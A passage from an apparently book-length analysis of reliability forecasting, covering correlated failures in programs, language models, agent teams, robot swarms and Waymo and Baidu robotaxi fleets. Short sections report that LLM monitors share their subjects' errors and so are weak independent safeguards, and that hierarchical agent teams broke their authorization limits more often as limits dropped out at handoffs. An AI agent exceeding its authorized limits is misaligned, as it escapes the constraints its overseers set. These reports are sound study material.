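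A better approach is to require confidence only in the next stage of operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the Airbus A320 family, which had made over 62 million flights, as an example. Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, far too few to justify confidence in the whole service life. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs in those months, they provide evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger. Salako and Muhammad describe later work that applies this idea to driverless cars and ties the size of each stage to a conservative forecast.

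Expanding in stages makes the forecast depend less on the prior, because no stage goes far beyond what the record already covers. The forecast for the first stage still depends heavily on the prior, but fewer people are exposed if the prior is wrong. The approach also assumes that the second stage uses the same software as the first, but operators of driverless fleets update theirs regularly.

### Updates that retrain a learned component

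When engineers repair an ordinary program, they can compare the old and new versions line by line and argue that most inputs will follow the same path as before. This is much harder for a learned component, such as a neural network that recognizes pedestrians. Retraining can change any of the many numbers its behaviour depends on, while the surrounding code stays the same. Engineers cannot identify the fault they removed, or show that the new version fails only where the old one did.

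An operator could instead rely on a conventional safety system that the update does not change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a system might keep a car's overall failure rate roughly constant while its learned software changes. But they call this only a first approximation, because the retrained software makes different mistakes and so changes the safety system's operational profile, the situations it has to handle. The safety system's failure rate can then rise, as the obstacle detector's did in the rainy city.

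The history of earlier updates may also provide evidence. Suppose an operator has retrained a component 20 times and no version was worse than the one before. Starting from no opinion, the operator can be about 95% confident (21/22) that the next version will be no worse. If the current version fails once in 10,000 demands, the formula from Littlewood and colleagues gives the new one a worst-case failure rate of about one in 20 before testing. After 1,000 realistic demands without a failure, that rate improves to about one in 8,400, nearly as good as the old version's.

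For modest requirements, an old record and a short new test can together support a useful forecast. The operator must have measured each past version well enough to know that it was no worse than the one before it, which is difficult when failures are rare. The forecast also assumes that the next update is typical of the previous ones, so 20 small updates would be poor evidence about a complete redesign.

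Published methods do not yet settle whether a failure record carries over to a new version. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count retraining as a change that puts the old record in doubt, but their calculation assumes the software stays fixed, and they leave updates to future work. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a template for safety arguments about autonomous systems that change over time. It requires developers to argue that each change is adequate, that they have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that their process for making changes is sound. Developers still have to find evidence that a retrained version is no worse.

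The difficulty is greatest for rare and fatal failures. Suppose a driverless car has matched the human death rate, and its operator is 95% confident that a retrained version is no worse. After 1.8 million miles without a death, the worst-case estimate for the new version is about twice the human rate. But that estimate is an average that includes about a 2% chance of a death rate some 50 times the human rate.

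## Experiments on machines that fail together

The methods described so far forecast the failure rate of one system. An operator with ten thousand machines also needs to know how many are likely to fail at once, which cannot be estimated from one machine's record, however long. Researchers have therefore given several programs, AI agents or robots the same task and counted how often they failed together.

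### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose three machines each fail on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail on the same demand with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each machine's failures come from a cause that stops all three at once, such as a corrupt map or a fault in code they share. That cause arises with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other failures remain independent, at about 0.009 per machine, so the chance that all three fail is

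0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001.

This is once in a thousand demands, a thousand times as often as before. Nearly all of these failures come from the shared cause, so increasing the number of machines from three to four, or even to forty, would make almost no difference.

Each machine still fails on one demand in 100, so no single machine's log would show the problem. An operator has to compare the logs demand by demand. When one machine fails, a given second machine also fails about 1% of the time if the failures are independent, and about 11% of the time with the shared cause. Over 10,000 demands, the two machines would fail together about once if the failures are independent and about eleven times with the shared cause, so a modest test can detect the difference at this failure rate.

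How much a shared cause matters depends on how many machines the task needs. The table gives the chance that the task fails on any one demand:

| Task | Independent failures | One tenth shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one machine is enough | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two of the three must work | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 100 |
| All three must work | 1 in 34 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 100 |

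A shared cause of failure is very harmful when the three machines are backups for one another. When all three have to work, it helps slightly, because failures that coincide spoil fewer demands than failures that happen separately. Adding machines helps when one working machine is enough, but hurts when all of them have to work. With ten machines and independent failures, the chance that none works is negligible, but the chance that at least one has failed is almost 10%, up from 3% with three machines.

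Systems that need two out of three machines to work often take a majority vote, which is counted by a component called the voter. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the two-out-of-three calculation to three AI agents that answer the same question, and includes the possibility that the voter fails. If the voter fails once in 500 demands, the system fails at least that often, no matter how many agents vote.

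Engineers have good grounds for treating hardware breakdowns as nearly independent. Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can put redundant components in separate cases, with separate power supplies and shielding. They have no comparable way to stop two programmers from making the same mistake.

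### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In N-version programming, a system runs several separately written programs and follows the majority. This relies on the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor, a tiny version of the job that Parnas thought nobody could program reliably. The students received 15 worked examples and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for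 each program, because a common set might have removed the faults that several programs shared.

The experimenters ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the 241 values in each program's output with those of a reference program, which had already handled several million test cases, and counted any difference as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs on which two or more failed. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the students are unlikely to have simply picked up the same mistakes in class.

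Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused only eight cases in which more than one program failed on the same input. Another mistake, overlooking one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line, caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail. A list of each program's faults would therefore have been a poor guide to how often the programs would fail together.

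Voting still helped. According to a later paper by the same researchers, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three on about 40. I think that would be a large gain for most purposes, but their failure data imply that a group would have failed on only about one input in a million if its programs had failed independently.

### The dispute over the experiment

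Knight and Leveson reported those averages in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming who later co-wrote the standard definitions of fault and failure, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph.

One complaint was that students had written the programs casually, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. They also said they knew of no data showing that any development method reduces joint failures.

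The critics also claimed that their own experiment with six programs gave different results. Only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 that engineers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that independence is a property of failures, so counting identical faults does not test it. In their own experiment, programs had failed together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code.

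Joseph objected to counting it as a failure when two of three programs give different wrong answers, because the voter then finds no majority and the system does not act on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. Joseph's distinction matters, though, when a system can stop safely. An aircraft in flight cannot, because it needs an answer, but Knight and Leveson's own 1986 paper describes Swedish railway software that turns the signals red when two programs disagree.

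The rebuttal comes from the people being criticized, but they had good outside support. In the NASA experiment reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by David Eckhardt ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the group, which included Kelly, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

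Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem. Their programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults in the connections between the parts of a large system.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

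Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed about 416 times each, on average, to produce that overall average. That is nearly all of the 429 inputs on which more than one program failed. This is probably because many of the programs had practically the same faults, which voting could not correct when two such programs were in the same group.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought the specification did not cause the joint failures in their own experiment. If ambiguity is the cause, generating more programs from the same specification will not remove it, even though AI agents can generate them easily.

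### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many AI agents run on a few language models, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

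On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

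The comparison with random choice probably overstates how much the models have in common, because question writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer that could mislead two unrelated models. However, tempting answers alone would not easily explain why models from the same company agree more. The measure also leaves out questions that only one model missed, so it does not give the probability that two models fail together.

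These shared errors make models less reliable at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used a language model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. An AI monitor is therefore a much less independent safeguard than a simple mechanical cut-off.

They also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, so error may not explain the whole difference. But the result shows that 20 apparently separate decisions can be far from independent.

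### Two agents built on one model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured joint failures directly. In each of 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another. An ordinary program scored the results so that a language model's judgment could not introduce a correlation between them. They registered their hypotheses beforehand.

When both agents used the same model, both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. On 90% of the missions where at least one agent failed, both did. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures. Using a different model from another vendor did not weaken it further, although the researchers had predicted it would.

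The agents' failures may be linked partly because some missions were hard for any agent, so the effect of changing the model is better evidence about shared weaknesses than the 90% figure. The agents also failed on more than a third of missions, and rarer failures might be more or less closely linked than these.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculate how little can be inferred from the separate records. Suppose four agents each have to complete one stage of a mission, and each succeeds 75% of the time. Multiplying the four rates gives a 32% chance that the whole mission succeeds. Without information about how the failures are linked, however, the true chance could be anywhere from zero, if the failures are spread so that every mission has one, to 75%, if the agents always fail on the same missions.

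Data on how often the stages succeed together narrow this range. In one set of four-stage missions, ten such statistics showed that the success rate was at least 25%, and four more raised that lower bound to 41%. The alternative is to assume a mathematical form for the dependence between stages and fit it to the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the form is wrong, more data make the estimate more precise without making it correct.

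### How errors spread between agents

Agents can also fail together because one passes an error to the next. Researchers usually study this by planting errors. They do so, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), because many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested the effect of planted faults on groups of agents with different structures. Accuracy fell by about 24% in chains, where each agent works on what the previous one produced, by 11% in groups of equals, and by 6% in hierarchies. The paper's explanation is that a higher-level agent sees several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one.

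That protection depends on the higher-level agent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted errors either in the manager of a group or in one of its workers. In groups of agents built with the LangGraph toolkit, an error in the manager made the whole system fail every time. In groups built with CrewAI, another toolkit, errors from the manager infected the group at 6.29 times the rate of errors from a worker. A hierarchy can therefore be the most dangerous structure when the manager is wrong, even though it can be the safest when a worker is wrong.

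*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites earlier findings of a different weakness in groups of equals, where an agent may defer to another agent that is wrong. It also cites findings that limiting the connections between agents can suppress errors while still letting useful information through.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes tests of six multi-agent workflows on a question-answering task, with false or irrelevant material planted either in the input that all the agents shared or in one agent's input. Planting it in the shared input lowered accuracy more in every combination. The paper's best method for predicting how the workflows would respond ranked the responses well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, but its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, only slightly better than those of much cruder methods.

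Experiments with planted errors can measure how far an error spreads but not how often errors occur, and a forecast needs both. Suppose a manager's errors always make the group fail, while a worker's do so one time in six. If the manager makes an error once in 10,000 tasks and the workers make one in every 100, the workers will cause about 17 times as many group failures.

Studies of the agents' own errors fill part of this gap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the errors that caused them. An error typically passed through five recorded steps before anyone could see its effect. It often started as a false belief that one agent sent to another, which then acted on it. The study's sample can't be used to estimate a failure rate because it includes only failed runs.

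Adding a supervisor can also improve one measure and worsen another. *MasDrift* (2026) compares single agents, groups of equals and hierarchies on 600 tasks that limit what the agents are authorized to do. Hierarchies completed more tasks but broke the limits more often. More than 70% of lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, whether the hierarchy had one level or three. Further levels added agents that could act on instructions missing the limit.

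### Robot teams and swarms

Physical robots can also break down and be repaired. In *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (2005), Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu modelled a Mars mission that needs two working robots after six days and must succeed with a probability of 0.99999. They used the expected lifetimes of each robot's parts, and the hours each part would be used, to calculate the robot's chance of surviving.

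| Team | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots, no spares | 0.99676 | 1 in 309 |
| Three robots, two needed | 0.999992 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Two repairable robots, one spare module | 0.999994 | 1 in 167,000 |

To reach the target with two robots and no spares, the engineers would need propulsion and computing modules that last 13.8 million hours on average, instead of 40,000 to 50,000. Adding a third robot or a spare part would be much easier.

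However, the model largely leaves out simultaneous failures. Each robot has about a 0.16% chance of failing during the six days. If one failure in 100 came from a cause that disabled the whole team, such as a dust storm or a software fault, the chance of losing all three robots would be about 1 in 62,000, and the mission would miss its target. The model also assumes that one spare can replace any kind of module, which favours the repairable team.

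A swarm is a large group of fairly simple robots whose collective behaviour emerges from their interactions. Researchers often assume that swarms tolerate faults because no single robot is essential. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini observe that people assert this much more often than they support it with evidence.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the fault tolerance of robot swarms with a reliability model and with trials in which they deliberately made robots fail. With the worst kind of partial failure, the swarm's reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew. Millard (2016) similarly writes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that robots that fail completely do a swarm little harm, but partly failed ones can cause problems that adding more robots will not solve.

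Suppose the robots in a swarm stay together by following one another's signals. If a robot loses all power, it drops out and the others carry on. But a robot whose wheels have jammed while its transmitter still works may hold its neighbours back. If each robot independently has a 1% chance of failing in this second way, and one such failure is enough to stop the swarm, ten robots have a 90% chance of finishing the task. A hundred robots have a 37% chance, and a thousand have about one chance in 23,000. Adding robots provides spares for those that lose all power, but it also makes it more likely that a jammed robot will stop the swarm.

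### What laboratory networks leave untested

Few of these experiments resemble years of continuous use. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million inputs represented about 20 years of operation, but the programs handled each input separately, so the test could not reveal damage that builds up over time. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes a similar gap in research on robot swarms, which has concentrated on sudden faults although many faults develop gradually. Gradual wear can also cause robots to fail together, because robots bought together and used equally may wear out at about the same time.

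Repair is also simpler in the laboratory than in the field. Knight and Leveson found and corrected all 45 known faults in their programs, but no system depended on the programs at the time. Stancliff and colleagues count the time and risk of a repair, but if several robots fail at once, their model repairs all but one instantly and at no cost. Most of the software failures in Kuhn's telephone data happened during recovery from another problem, a condition these experiments mostly omit.

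Each machine's software also stays fixed during measurement in these experiments. An operator may update a whole fleet within hours and give every machine the same new fault, as happened in 2024 when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world. An update can also change how closely the machines' failures are linked, so the operator needs new joint measurements after each one. An operator that updates its fleet every month has only a month to collect them.

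## Field records of robots and driverless fleets

Field records include the wear, repairs, updates and unexpected human behaviour that laboratory experiments mostly leave out, but nobody controls the conditions.

### Early mobile robots

In *Reliability Analysis of Mobile Robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) studied two years of failures in 13 mobile robots of seven models from three manufacturers. The robots ran for an average of 8 hours between failures and were available less than half the time. Among robots used outdoors, the platform (the vehicle itself) caused 42% of the failures and the control system caused 29%.

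Availability depends on both the time between failures and the time a repair takes:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair).

If robots run for an average of 8 hours between failures but are available less than half the time, their repairs must take more than 8 hours on average. With one-hour repairs, the same robots would have been available 89% of the time without failing less often per hour of operation.

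*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) gives a range of 6 to 20 hours between failures for robots in search-and-rescue and military use. At a constant failure rate, a robot that averages 6 hours between failures has a 72% chance of completing a two-hour mission, and one that averages 20 hours has a 90% chance. The range covers very different conditions. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of 15 models, including a short deployment in the rubble of the World Trade Center and the two years of regular use described above, so an average over all the studies would not describe any particular robot.

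These records were still useful for forecasting because failures were so frequent. By the 3/T rule, 24 hours without a failure would be good evidence that a new robot was more reliable than the 8-hour average.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Driverless taxis now provide a much longer record. Waymo has about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas for which it publishes crash rates.

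The company's main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. They took the crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and the mileage from Waymo's website, then estimated how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles. Waymo still uses this method of estimation, which has four main parts.

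1. *Same places and vehicles.* The researchers use state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

2. *Same mix of streets.* They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a taxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is with a rate of 5.

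3. *Unreported crashes.* About 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, by NHTSA's estimate, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for them. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

4. *Vehicles instead of crashes.* American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's log counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the second figure is the right one to compare it with.

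On the latest figures, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, so an error in the 32% estimate could change the size of Waymo's advantage but could hardly eliminate it.

In the 56.7-million-mile study, the largest improvement was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent than expected (interval 87% to 99%). Intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (interval 76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent, as were secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision. Kusano and colleagues found no significant increase in any of the 11 crash types they examined.

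Waymo's latest figures, over nearly five times the distance, show a similar pattern:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
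| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Their share is larger because, although they have fallen by nearly half, other crashes have fallen much more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. The comparison needs no mileage data, and its findings agree in direction with Waymo's, but a change in the mix cannot show whether a fleet crashes less often.

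### Injuries, serious injuries and deaths

How much the record can show depends on how many crashes of each severity human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo publishes percentages and numbers of crashes avoided, from which the approximate totals follow:

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
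| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The first two results are too large to be due to chance. The third is also strong, although it rests on only three recorded crashes. The 95% interval for the number expected at Waymo's true rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is about 85% below the human figure of 58. The main doubt is whether the count is complete, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and it lists cases as "unknown" until it obtains the report. A few late reports could double or triple the count, but it would still be far below 58.

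The evidence weakens quickly when crashes are divided into smaller groups. For example, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with about 13 expected from human drivers, a difference the company does not count as significant.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to reach a statistical conclusion about deaths. Its distance is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to support such a conclusion, but at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. *Data*, a newspaper report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. Few people would blame Waymo for that death, but a comparison that counts deaths involving human drivers regardless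 of fault has to include it.

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 20% chance of causing no more than one. Only one death over this distance would therefore be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, though the comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads.

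Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but it depends on the simulation and covers only crashes that human drivers have already had, not new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

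### Criticism of the comparison

Independent researchers have checked the finding that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes their study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept the 22% of the remaining 736 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

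The result depends on the researchers' judgment of which Waymo crashes were reportable. If they had counted 50% more, the reduction would have been 53%, and only a much larger error would eliminate the difference. But the study is not completely independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage.

The results varied more between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to give little weight to either the 35% figure or Waymo's own much more favourable one for the city.

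Another objection is that the benchmark includes old cars, drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* calls for a comparison with cars of the same age that have modern driver assistance. Some critics cited by Infobae think the current comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to make little difference. This study is not independent either, because the insurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo. Emergency braking is also an unlikely explanation for a 96% reduction at intersections, since it mainly prevents rear-end collisions.

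Including drunk and distracted drivers in the comparison is right if the purpose is to estimate how many injuries the cars prevent today, which is how Waymo defends the choice. It is less useful for deciding whether the software drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It gives a similar answer to the suggestion that it compare its cars with taxis or other ride-hailing services. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted that comparison for San Francisco, but with only about a million driverless miles from Waymo. At the company's current injury crash rate, less than one such crash would be expected over that distance.

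Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites this as a limitation of the IIHS injury result. Waymo concedes that this explains part of the benefit, but notes that its count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The equal reductions in injury crashes and airbag crashes support Waymo's reply.

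The most important criticism for forecasting is that Waymo combines the results of every software version since the service began. The company replies, correctly, that splitting the data into smaller groups would make the results less certain and that most of the miles are recent. Almost 80% of the miles came after January 2025, and about 37% came in the first half of 2026. But a dangerous new version would have little effect on the combined results for some time. If cars with a new version drove 4 million miles in their first week and had twice the usual injury rate, they would add fewer than three extra crashes to a total of 183.

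### Whether the rates held over time

Comparing editions of Waymo's figures is a simple way to test whether an earlier crash rate predicts later crashes. In March, Waymo (2026) reported results for just over 170 million miles, and an edition of its figures with the same percentages gives the numbers of crashes avoided. Together they imply about 119 injury crashes, or 0.70 per million miles. At that rate, the cars would have had about 71 more by 271 million miles, while the latest figures imply about 64 more.

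The same method predicts about 28 more crashes with an airbag deployment, and the later figures show about 33. It predicts 1.8 more crashes with a serious injury or death, but the implied total did not rise. Chance could explain all these differences. The test is approximate because the later edition, unlike the March edition, includes Atlanta, and because Waymo can revise earlier data. Even so, a constant rate was a good forecast for a fleet whose software and routes were changing.

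### Atlanta as a test of transfer

Atlanta provides a better test of whether Waymo's crash record predicts its crash rate in a new setting, because the forecast can rely entirely on data from other cities. We can make a simple forecast by assuming either that Waymo's crash rate is the same everywhere or that it stays the same percentage below that of local drivers.

Waymo's March edition, with data to the end of 2025, covers four areas but not Atlanta. By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. A rate of 0.70 injury crashes per million miles predicts 6 over that distance. Human drivers would have had about 56, so an 82% reduction predicts 10. The published rate for Atlanta implies that the actual number was 7.

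Both forecasts were reasonably accurate, and 7 crashes are too few to show which method is better. The other areas give some support to the first:

| Area | Miles without a driver | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
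| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The benchmark crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's own rate is only slightly higher in San Francisco. This may be because the software avoids most of the mistakes that make some cities dangerous for human drivers, or because the benchmarks are less accurate than they look, since people in different cities may report different shares of their crashes to the police. The percentage reduction depends heavily on the benchmark, so a forecaster who applies Waymo's own rate to a new city at least avoids relying on that city's benchmark.

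The Atlanta record is convincing evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, since seven crashes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 per million miles, roughly a quarter of the human rate. It is much weaker evidence about serious injuries. In June, Waymo (2026) pointed out that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious injury or death over the first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, while its cars had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time. Over the longer distance now available, that chance is still about 15%, so evidence that serious crashes are also rarer in Atlanta has to come from the other cities.

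Waymo also chose Atlanta and decided when its cars were ready to operate there, so the result may not apply to a city that Waymo would consider harder. None of its five areas has much snow, but Denver does, and Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon start driving there without anyone behind the wheel. The delivery robots' record in a city without snow gave no upper limit on their failure rate in a city with snow, and the same applies to Waymo's record.

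### Airports, freeways and other new settings

Airports provide a weaker test. Waymo says its safety performance remained robust after it expanded into airport service, but it breaks down its crash rates by city and type of crash, not by whether a car was at an airport. If airport trips are a small share of the mileage, their crash rate could be much higher than that of other trips without noticeably changing the overall rate.

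The main comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to correct how its cars operated around construction sites. According to *Data*, NHTSA's records showed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Waymo had therefore found a problem serious enough to stop the service before it appeared in that city's crash record, which is a point in favour of its monitoring. But anyone who relied on the crash record alone would have seen no reason for the pause.

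Most of Waymo's newer cities do not appear in the published rates. The service has opened to the public in Nashville, Houston and Dallas, among others. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands to 15 cities, its cars keep meeting unexpected situations they have no script for. Waymo has also begun testing its software in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. The company treats its earlier record as a reason to start testing, not as a substitute for testing, which seems right because the published data show little about the effect of changing vehicles.

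### When many cars stop at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that at least 100 stopped and that some passengers were inside for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because of the traffic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), one passenger saw a message promising help within five minutes, but nobody came. No one was injured.

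The police blamed a "system malfunction" without saying what had gone wrong, and Baidu made no immediate comment. Without knowing the cause, outsiders cannot tell whether a repair would prevent the same failure or whether it could happen in other cities. The size of the fleet is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reports that Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the number at more than 1,000.

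The cars must have stopped for a shared reason, because separate breakdowns could not plausibly explain the event. If 1,000 cars each broke down independently once in 1,000 hours, one car would stop every hour on average, and 100 would practically never stop in the same hour.

Dividing the number of stopped cars by distance would hide this. Singh reports that Baidu's cars had driven more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver, so one hundred stopped cars is about one per 1.9 million kilometres. But as with the delivery robots' map server, the relevant exposure is how long the shared system has been running. On that measure, the record contains one large failure in a few years, which is too little data to estimate a rate.

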